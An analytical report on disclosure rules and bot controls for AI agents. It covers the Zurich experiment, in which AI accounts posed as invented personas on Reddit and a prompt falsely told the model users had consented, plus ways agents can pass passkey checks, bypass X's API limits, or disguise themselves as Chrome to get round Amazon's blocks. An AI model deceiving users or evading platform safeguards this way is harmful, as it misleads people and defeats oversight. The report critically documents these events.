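Labels can inform readers about who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

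A label in a chat window may tell users nothing new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. At least 98% knew it was an AI chatbot whether or not they saw a label, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group remembered seeing one. A comment thread on a forum, where most accounts belong to humans, is probably closer to the first experiment, so a label there would give many readers information they lacked.

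Knowing the source did not make people harder to persuade in either experiment. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between AI-labelled and unlabelled messages was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. The messages were sober, evidence-based arguments about issues on which few people had strong views. The researchers expect that a label might reduce persuasion more when the text imitates a personal story, which agents with human personas may well write.

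Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent label in the EU's design, showing it before the chat and keeping a banner up throughout. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it, and the experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing that shift by more than 3.7 points in either direction. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group that also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

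So disclosing a chatbot's purpose may help more than disclosing that it is AI, though not every warning of this kind will work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter users, with 2,610 participants. A basic AI label made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the system but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them. The British participants may have resisted better because they knew exactly which way the chatbot would try to sway them. Article 50(1) does not require disclosure of purpose, and a regulator would have trouble checking such a disclosure because an agent's instructions are stored in a file on its operator's computer.

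Covert persuasion is not always effective, either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot rarely had occasion to discuss the subject. The result is less reassuring for public forums, where an agent can search for threads in which people are already discussing it.

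Labels do affect trust, mostly in the person who uses them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. This is consistent with the null results above, because people can rate an argument poorly and still shift their views towards it. The loss of trust gives operators a good reason not to label their agents when the law doesn't require it.

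AI labels seem to have little effect on cooperation, but the evidence is thin. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found no detectable change in how much people contributed to a group when one teammate was labelled as an AI. Participants saw only anonymous group results, so they couldn't tell what the AI teammate did, whereas people can when an agent replies to them by name.

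Filtering may be the best reason to have labels, but these experiments barely test it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so they couldn't measure how many would have left the conversation. The studies reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* found that AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post, which suggests that few readers filter by hand. If the label is attached to the account, as Reddit's [App] label is, software could let a reader or moderator hide every labelled agent at once, even if labels changed nobody's mind. The Act's machine-readable marks could let software filter individual posts too, although source code doesn't have to carry them. These filters would catch only agents that their operators or suppliers have labelled, and in the EU a hobbyist can probably leave the label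 off.

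## Reddit: an undisclosed experiment, bot labels and human checks

A platform can require labels where the law does not, and its communities can ban undisclosed AI. The discussion site Reddit leaves many such rules to the volunteers who moderate its topic forums, called subreddits. The subreddit r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members, doesn't allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich broke that rule more than 1,500 times. The moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

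### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, people post opinions they are willing to reconsider, and other users argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to replies that modify their view. The Zurich team counted deltas to measure how well language models persuade people who don't know they are reading AI. The researchers never published a full paper, but their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method.

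The team's software selected new posts that could be answered without knowledge of anything after 2023 and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the replies received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mix of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

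The software generated 16 replies to each post, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, most often around 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. Because of this review, the accounts were not quite agents, but somebody repeating the experiment with OpenClaw could leave it out.

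Many of the comments used invented personas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives examples including a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who criticised Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission, and found that 43% claimed some identity for the writer and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the comments and they checked samples of its labels.

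The profiling step relied on another falsehood. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team told the model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The team had not asked the users for consent. The model could not check the claim, which is a general weakness of safeguards that rely on a model refusing improper requests. The team probably also broke its model provider's terms, since Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's policies required customers to disclose when people were dealing with an automated system.

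### How persuasive the comments were

The draft summary gives the share of comments that won a delta in each condition.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. The results for the personalised and generic conditions overlap almost completely, so the profiling used for personalisation, the most intrusive part of the experiment, apparently made little difference, if any.

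The comparison with human users is open to two objections. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the models could invent personal stories, whereas honest human debaters are limited to what has happened to them. The experiment may therefore show that lying helps in a debate, whether a person or a model does it. Many people also reply without much effort, which makes the 3% baseline easy to beat. The team partly answered this second objection, but not Willison's, by comparing its accounts with individual users who had a strong record of winning deltas. The generic condition still did better than about 96% of them.

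There are also problems with the data. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared, so the percentages are based on only 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, or 7.7%. That is far below 18%, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the lower one presumably includes comments on the missing posts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the team did not control for bots among the people it was trying to persuade. Some of the deltas may have come from other language models.

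A delta also records what someone thought at the time, and the team did not check whether they still thought it later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a tiny effect from covert persuasion, which doesn't contradict the Zurich results because people on r/changemyview had asked for arguments against a particular view.

This is weak evidence that AI argues better than people do, but better evidence that AI comments can pass as human on a forum whose members read arguments closely. According to the researchers, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, and the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

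### How the experiment came to light

Reddit's own systems caught most of the accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers told the forum Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of their original 34 accounts within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still see the forum, but nobody else sees its posts. The other 13 accounts kept posting, averaging 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be their combined figure, because four months at that rate would produce 1,200 to 1,800 comments, about the experiment's total. Each remaining account posted roughly once a day, after a plausible delay, which left very little for an automated system to detect.

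Alpert and Adams ask whether Reddit left those 13 accounts running because its detection failed or because it chose not to act. A detection failure seems more likely, since Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company had not known about the experiment while it was going on. Reddit had apparently hidden nearly two-thirds of one team's accounts without realising that the same team ran them all.

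The researchers finished the experiment on their own schedule, then wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025 because their plan included a disclosure step. The moderators told users on 26 April and said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's first response, which was that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university did give the lead researcher a formal warning.

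After the story became public, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", said that Reddit had banned all the accounts, and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The university then told reporters that its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. That advice was not binding. The committee planned stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

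All of this happened because the researchers came forward, and most of it because they had an employer that people could complain to. Even then, the university kept their names private. A hobbyist who ran the same software from home would have no ethics committee and no reason to write to the moderators. California's BOT Act would probably not have applied, because the comments were not meant to influence a sale or an election.

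### Reddit's rules of March 2026

After the experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would need to know whether its users were human. According to Social Media Today, he added, "we never want to know your name or who you are". The detailed rules came on 25 March 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)".

Automated accounts that follow Reddit's rules now carry an [App] label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions: "Developer Platform App" for software built with Reddit's tools and "App" for other automated accounts. Since 31 March, the label has appeared on the account's profile instead of its content. Developers can register their accounts, and Reddit also labels some that it has identified itself. It encourages people to keep automation and personal posting in separate accounts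 because the two can be hard to distinguish. PPC Land (2026) gives the example of a moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment by hand. That account might still get the label, and Huffman acknowledged the grey area.

An operator who wants an agent to pass as human won't register it, so the platform has to detect it. Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anybody sees what they post. PPC Land first presented these removals as part of the new policy, then corrected its article because they were a long-standing practice and the number had not gone up. The figure doesn't show how many bots Reddit misses, how many of the removed accounts belonged to people, or how many operators open new accounts after a removal.

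Reddit may now ask an account that it suspects of being automated but can't classify to confirm that a human is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Unusually rapid posting or technical anomalies can trigger a check, according to TechSpot. PPC Land suggests that the suspected accounts may include web agents, which use Reddit's ordinary pages without registering as an app. Huffman promised that these checks would be rare and would not extend to the whole site.

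User reports also count towards suspicion, including informal comments that call somebody a bot. Readers who know a community well may spot things that software misses. They may also accuse people of being bots because they disagree with them, and Huffman's post did not describe specific safeguards against that.

Reddit is not trying to keep AI-written text off the site. Huffman called AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", and said the aim for now is to ensure that a real person is behind each account (Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). Individual communities can still set stricter rules, as r/changemyview does, but verifying that a person is behind an account won't help them enforce rules about AI-written text.

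### What a passkey proves

For now, the checks use passkeys and similar features built into devices, such as Apple's Face ID. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key that a phone, computer or password manager stores for a particular website. When the website sends a request, the owner typically approves it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device sends back a signed answer that only that key could have produced. The website never receives the fingerprint or the key.

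At best, Reddit learns that somebody unlocked a device that holds the account's passkey. It doesn't learn who that was, whether the same person has unlocked passkeys for fifty other accounts, or who writes the account's posts before and after the check. An operator can answer the request on a phone in a few seconds and leave the agent to carry on posting. The agent might even pass the check without the operator if it controls a computer on which a password manager is already unlocked. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Huffman's post as saying that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something".

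The Zurich accounts would have passed the human check, because a researcher was reading every comment before it went up and could have unlocked a phone as well. The accounts might never have been checked, since they posted about once a day and rapid posting is one of the main triggers. Passkeys are more useful against someone who runs thousands of accounts, because a few seconds of human attention for each one adds up to a lot of work.

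Reddit has chosen to begin with the method that reveals the least about its users, which also provides the least proof, but it is considering stronger ones. One is World ID, a biometric personhood credential from the company Tools for Humanity. World ID would make it harder for one operator to verify fifty accounts, though it wouldn't show who wrote a post. Reddit's last resort is a government ID, checked by an outside company. Huffman described this as the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and would use it only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia. Many users replied that they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory.

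In July 2026, Reddit turned to AI tools of its own (Chen's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026)). In October it announced that people would have to log in even to read the site, which Huffman justified partly as a way to curb scraping and automated traffic (Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026)). This should make it harder to copy Reddit's content in bulk, but agents that post already have accounts to log in with. To show how well its human checks work, Reddit would still have to publish how many accounts it challenges, how many pass, and how many of those that fail belong to people.

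### False alarms when bots are rare

That last number could be large even if the detector is good. Suppose a hypothetical site has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to undisclosed agents and 999,000 to people. If its detector flags 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, the site challenges 900 agents and 9,990 people, so about eleven of every twelve challenges go to people.

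The detector is as accurate as before, but people so outnumber agents that 1% of the people is more than 90% of the agents. In general, if agents make up a share *b* of all accounts, and the detector flags a share *d* of agents and a share *f* of people, then the share of flagged accounts that are agents is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same invented detector, that share depends heavily on how common agents are.

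| Agents per million accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents as a share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Repeating the scan would affect more people. If the site ran it every month and the errors fell on people at random each time, about 11% of its human users would face at least one challenge in a year. In practice, the scan would probably flag the same people repeatedly, perhaps because they post quickly or use unusual software.

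Even a mild check, such as asking people to unlock a phone, could restrict more people than agents when it follows a fairly accurate detector. Suppose that 5% of the people in the first row of the table fail the check, because they have no suitable device or don't trust the request, and that half of the flagged agents pass because their operators step in. The site would then restrict about 500 people and 450 agents.

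Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would challenge about 1.2 million people. To keep Huffman's promise that checks would be rare, Reddit needs a far lower false-positive rate. The usual way to lower it is to require stronger evidence before flagging an account, which will tend to let inconspicuous agents escape.

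### Mistaken bans at Meta

Reports from Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, show how much harm a false alarm can do when it leads straight to a ban. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on the two sites. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review (Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*).

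Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *New York Times* intervened. Her difficulty was evidently getting anyone to look at her proof of identity.

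More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had made the five bans the *Times* asked about. Meta may well be right, but the 13% reduction is hard to judge without knowing how many mistakes human staff were making. A lower error rate also doesn't help somebody who was wrongly banned and whose appeal goes to another automated system.

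The same thing happens with bot detection, though none of these bans was for being a bot. One Reddit user, responding to Huffman's announcement, said she lost an Instagram account after Meta wrongly flagged it as automated, and didn't get it back even after sending in videos of herself. A person who loses an account may lose years of work, customers and contacts, whereas an operator who loses an agent's account can register another in minutes. Reddit's passkey check is much easier on wrongly suspected people than Meta's process because they can clear things up quickly, but an operator with an agent can complete it just as quickly.

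### Digg's shutdown

Digg faced a different problem in early 2026, when it had too many bots. The site, founded in 2004 and once very popular, lets users share links and vote on them. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it back in 2025 and opened a new version to the public in January 2026. They had expected bots and planned to combine several signals of whether an account was genuine. They thought people in some communities might even have to prove that they owned a product before posting about it.

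Digg closed two months after its relaunch. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes a letter from Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, who wrote that spammers had arrived within hours of the launch because Google Search still gave weight to links from the site. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' tools, but "None of it was enough", Mezzell wrote. Digg ranked links by votes, so automated accounts could determine what everybody else saw, and the staff could no longer tell which votes were real.

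On a site like that, false alarms are probably a smaller problem than missed bots. If a large share of new accounts are automated, most of the accounts a detector flags will be bots, as in the last row of the table. But the bots it misses can still outvote the people, and banned operators can keep coming back. Reddit has a big advantage because it had a huge human population and many volunteer moderators before agents became common, whereas a new site has to find its first human users while the bots are already there. Reddit also had $726 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to spend on the problem.

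Bots may not have been the only reason Digg failed. Reuters reported that the company had also failed to find product-market fit against established platforms. Even a modest number of bots will make up a high proportion of users on a site that struggles to attract people. Mezzell said a much smaller team, with Rose working full time, would try to rebuild Digg as something other than an alternative to the big platforms.

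## X: paid API access and automation rules

Reddit and Digg had to infer from an account's behaviour whether a program was running it. X, formerly Twitter, has built its bot controls around its API, which programs need a key to use. It charges for each post a program makes, blocks most automated replies and bans automation outside the API.

### How an API controls a program

An operator who wants to run a bot through X's API registers as a developer and creates an "app", which is X's record of the program. X issues keys for the app. The operator then logs in to the account that will post and authorises the app to use it through OAuth, a standard procedure. According to X's *Changelog*, all developers have had access to a version of OAuth that lets an app request only the permissions it needs since December 2021. For example, an app could be allowed to read a list of followers but not to send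 private messages.

Each time the program makes a request, X's servers can check that the key is valid, that the account has permitted the action, that the program is within its rate limit (the maximum number of requests allowed in a given period) and that the operator has credit left. If a request to post fails any of these checks, the post never appears. Detection is slower because a platform usually has to watch a bot for a while before it can act.

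X can also withdraw a single function. In August 2025 it stopped programs on its free tier from liking posts and following accounts, to combat fake engagement. In April 2026 it removed likes, follows and quote posts from every "self-serve" plan, meaning any plan a developer can buy without negotiating a contract. (Both changes appear in X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of the changelog.)

X can cut off a whole app by revoking its API keys, as it did in January 2026 to "InfoFi" apps, which rewarded people with crypto tokens for posting about a project. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed them for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", Social Media Today reported. Two of the products, Kaito's Yaps and Cookie DAO's Snaps, shut down immediately and related tokens lost much of their value, according to OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash*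 (2026). Revocation probably worked so well because these businesses couldn't run without the API. A hobbyist whose agent loses its key has much less to lose, and the agent can still use X through the website.

### From free access to a price per post

In November 2021 Twitter offered free API access to anyone who signed up, and a higher free tier to developers whose intended uses it had approved. X ended both tiers in 2023. Developers on the new free tier could post up to 1,500 times a month but couldn't read other people's posts. X charged $100 a month for a plan that allowed 3,000 posts and 10,000 reads, and $5,000 a month for one that allowed 300,000 posts and a million reads. It later raised the price of the cheaper plan to $200.

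X began testing pay-per-use pricing in October 2025 and opened it to everyone on 6 February 2026. Developers buy credits in advance and pay for each request. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) notes that X intends the new plan for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users, while commercial services still need an Enterprise contract. Recent users of the free tier got a single $10 voucher. OpenTweet's *X API Pay-Per-Use* reports that X started moving the remaining $200 subscribers to pay-per-use on 1 June, and according to Blotato, the $5,000 subscriptions began to end after 1 September. By November, X advertised no subscriptions. It capped pay-per-use customers at 3 million post reads a month and offered new ones $20 in free credits with their first purchase.

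Charging for posts also helps with enforcement, because buying credits normally leaves a payment record. That record is a better lead to an operator than an email address, which might be all X has for an ordinary account.

### What 50 posts a day cost

X's July 2026 price table lists $0.015 for a plain post, $0.20 for a post with a link, and $0.01 for a "summoned" reply, which answers someone who mentioned or quoted the account. Reading another person's post costs $0.005. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, checked the prices on 4 October and found them unchanged.

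Suppose an agent posts 50 times a day.

| What the agent does each day | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 summoned replies | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| 50 plain posts | $0.75 | $22.50 |
| 45 plain posts and 5 with links | $1.68 | $50.25 |
| 50 posts with links | $10.00 | $300.00 |
| Reads 2,400 posts by other people | $12.00 | $360.00 |

An agent that posts 50 times a day makes 1,500 posts in a 30-day month, which was the cap on X's free tier in 2023. That agent could have run for free then but now costs $22.50 a month, and the free starter credits would cover almost all of the first month.

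The last row matters for agents that join conversations. If an agent runs every half hour and reads 50 new posts each time, it reads 2,400 a day, which costs 16 times as much as publishing 50 plain posts. A bot that announces the weather doesn't need to read anything on X. An agent that only answers people who summon it is also cheap to run, because X charges $0.001 for each mention of an account if the account owns the app. Fifty mentions and fifty replies a day would cost $16.50 a month.

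The price of X's API, like Reddit's passkey checks, mainly burdens large networks. It is unlikely to stop one person with one agent, but it would be a serious obstacle to somebody running thousands. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. If each of those accounts had made 50 plain posts a day through the API, the bill would have been $945,000 a month.

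### X's rules for automated accounts

X's *Developer Guidelines* require every bot that uses the API to carry an "Automated" label under its name. The bot's bio must say that the account is a bot and who operates it, and the operator must link it to an account that a human manages. The label was optional when Twitter launched it in 2022, and the company said it would not audit the accounts that adopted it, according to Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots*. X's *About automated account labels* now attributes the requirement to the company's automation rules, although the April 2026 version of those rules doesn't mention labels.

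As written, X's rules go much further than the BOT Act, because X asks for an operator's name and forbids bots from impersonating humans on any subject. But the guidelines don't require the linked account to use its owner's real name, so a reader who follows the link may find only another pseudonym. The usual penalty is the loss of an account or API key, which matters less to an operator than a fine would.

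X's *Automation rules* are even stricter about replies. A bot may reply to people or mention them only if they have asked for it or clearly shown that they want it, for example by replying to one of the bot's posts. Following the bot doesn't count. The bot may send only one reply per interaction and must stop when asked. It may not search for a keyword and reply to people who used it. A bot that uses AI to write replies also needs X's explicit written approval in advance, even if the replies are helpful.

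Since 23 February 2026, X has enforced part of this through its API, which accepts a reply from a self-serve customer only if the author of the original post has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. Enterprise customers are exempt. X said it introduced the limit because of spam written by language models. On the same day, Willison complained about "reply guy tools", programs that answer people's posts with generic comments, often ending in a question to keep the person talking.

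An OpenClaw agent that looks for threads about films would therefore be unable to join them, whatever its instructions. It could still post its opinions on its own profile. X permits automated posts for "entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes", though it is unclear whether AI-written ones need approval. The *Automation rules* require approval only for reply bots, while the *Developer Guidelines* apply a single approval requirement to "AI-Generated Content & Replies".

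### Reddit's fees and approval rule

Reddit also started charging for its API in 2023. Thousands of its forums went dark that June in protest, because the fees threatened the independent apps through which many people used the site (Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest*, 2023). According to the blog Molehill, developers have had to apply for new API credentials since November 2025, stating their purpose, the data they need, the subreddits involved and the number of requests they expect to make. Older credentials continued to work. Data365's *How to Get a Reddit API Key in 2026* confirms that approval is now required but says Reddit's help pages give no starting date. X lets almost anyone who can pay start at once and requires approval only for particular uses, whereas Reddit can refuse a bad project before its first post if the applicant describes it honestly.

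### Agents that use the ordinary website

None of these checks applies to an agent that uses browser automation. X forbids such automation and threatens permanent suspension for it, but can enforce the rule only when it detects a violation. In February 2026, Bier warned that X might suspend accounts if no human was tapping on the screen, and he told developers to connect bots only through the official API for now, PiunikaWeb reported. A platform can also sue over automated access, as Amazon did with the AI company Perplexity.

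The 42,000 accounts that X removed in July suggest that much automation takes place outside the API. X had blocked unsolicited replies from self-serve customers five months earlier, so most of those accounts were probably posting some other way. Bier said most of them were posting about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion. He also described one spammer who changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. X took 12 to 18 hours to respond, which he considered a great improvement on the old Twitter.

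In April, X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, or about 300,000 a day, according to Social Media Today. Like Reddit's count of daily removals, that figure doesn't show how many bots X missed. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports that Bier said the same month that no technology existed to fix spam replies to crypto posts. The sweeps also caught human users. In May, people with long-standing accounts complained that X had flagged them as automated, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

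In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness directly by trying to run a bot on eight platforms through their ordinary websites. They created the accounts by hand. A program then logged in and published a post it had generated with OpenAI's models, GPT-4o for text and DALL·E 3 for images. The team checked regularly between 10 June and 31 July 2024 whether the platforms had flagged or removed anything.

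| Platform | What happened |
|---|---|
| X | Posted; no action, although X banned automation outside the API |
| Reddit | Posted in the team's own private subreddit; no rule broken |
| Mastodon | Posted without the required bot label; no action |
| LinkedIn | Posted on the first attempt |
| Facebook | Three suspensions, then posted from a fourth account |
| Instagram | Three suspensions, then posted from a fourth account |
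| Threads | Lost access with each Instagram suspension, then posted after a phone check |
| TikTok | Posted after repeated CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop programs); no AI label added |

The paper's abstract concludes that all eight platforms "failed to detect and prevent" the bots. This is a little harsh on Meta, which suspended three accounts on Facebook and three on Instagram before one succeeded on each platform. The Reddit result is also weak evidence about enforcement, since the bot broke no rules there.

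A larger problem is that the bots hardly did anything. For ethical reasons, the team didn't let them reply to, like or follow anybody, and apart from a video on TikTok, they posted only the word "test". Human moderators had no reason to investigate, and no detector could have recognised the text as AI-written. An agent that comments all day gives a platform far more evidence to detect it with. The experiment shows that in 2024 a person with modest programming skills could get a bot onto all eight sites without using an API, but not how long a busy agent would last on X in late 2026, after two years of changes to X's detection.

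The API rules therefore weaken the incentive to follow them. Suppose someone wants an agent to reply to 50 strangers a day on X. Even if they get approval, label the account and pay for credits, the API rejects the replies because nobody summoned the agent. Someone who ignores the rules pays X nothing and can reply to anyone until X catches the account. Companies that followed the rules have already lost functions. Ordinal, which makes a tool for managing posts, had to tell customers it could no longer add comments from their accounts under most posts by other people, even though those customers were presumably choosing the comments themselves.

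The API limits still have an effect because they removed the cheapest and most reliable way to send automated replies in bulk. Anyone who sends them through the website instead risks permanent suspension. That risk is a real deterrent for a company or someone with a large following, but much less so for an operator who can replace the account in minutes.

### The platforms' reasons, and the people who lost access

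Spam is the reason X gives most often, and Bier's account of the July sweep supports it. Platforms also want to control who copies their data. X bars developers from using its posts to train AI models other than its own, Grok. According to Social Media Today, Reddit began restricting access partly because it wanted a share of the money AI companies were making from models trained on its users' posts. A developer quoted by Fortune (2023) said Reddit's staff had also mentioned the cost of running servers and the "opportunity costs of users not using the official app".

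X has a commercial interest in agents too. In July Bier said that "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop" went against X's mission. A month later the company was giving free API credits to paying users of Grok Bot, its own agent, which can search posts, check mentions and write reports on trends (Hutchinson, 2026, *X offers free API credits for its Grok Bot*). It also creates a developer account for users who don't have one. That same week X opened an API for businesses to build chatbots that answer their customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). These agents mostly read, or answer people who have approached them, so they don't contradict Bier outright. But X decides which agents count as useful, and it profits when operators choose its own.

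The effect of the new prices on makers of hobby bots depends on what they were paying before. OpenTweet points out that a bot making a few plain posts a day now costs single-digit dollars a month, where the alternative used to be a $200 subscription. People who had stayed on the free tier now have to pay. Bots that share links cost much more to run. One that announces ten new scientific papers a day, with a link to each, would cost $60 a month. Removing the links would reduce that to $4.50 but make the bot much less useful. X still offers free access to what it calls public utility apps.

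Researchers lost more because the tiers introduced in 2023 had no equivalent to Twitter's academic track. That track, created in January 2021, gave access to the full archive with a cap of 10 million posts. At current prices, reading 10 million posts would cost $50,000 and take at least four months under the pay-per-use cap. Reddit promised in 2023 that researchers would keep free access, but by August 2024 House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were pressing it to open its data to American researchers, citing the access that other companies already gave.

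Besides charging for API access, X's developer policy requires written permission to publish research that uses its API or posts to identify rule-breaking on X. The policy lists a separate contact for researchers seeking data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives them some rights of access to large platforms' data. Outside that process, anyone who uses X's data to measure how many unlabelled agents the company misses needs its consent to publish the result.

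## Amazon v. Perplexity: enforcing terms of service in court

When an agent uses a website's ordinary pages, the platform has no API key to revoke. It can try to block the agent, close the account the agent uses, or go to court. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. The lawsuit, *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on how the main anti-hacking law applies to such agents. In August 2026, the court ruled against Amazon at this stage of the case. The judges decided that when somebody sends Comet to Amazon, it is the user, not Perplexity, who enters Amazon's computers. That protects Perplexity but may leave people who run agents more legally exposed.

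### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer. A user who has logged in to Amazon can tell Comet's agent, the Assistant, to buy toilet paper. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Only the browser communicates with Amazon. An OpenClaw agent with a browser and a hosted model works in much the same way, with the model provider's servers in place of Perplexity's.

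Amazon's terms of service, the Conditions of Use, require agents to identify themselves. A browser can do this through its user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser in each request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon says Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome.

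In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop, according to Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it, and Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. Kaba's letter followed on 31 October with a deadline of 3 November, and Amazon sued on 4 November. This is Amazon's version of events, and the case hasn't gone to trial.

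### The arguments on each side

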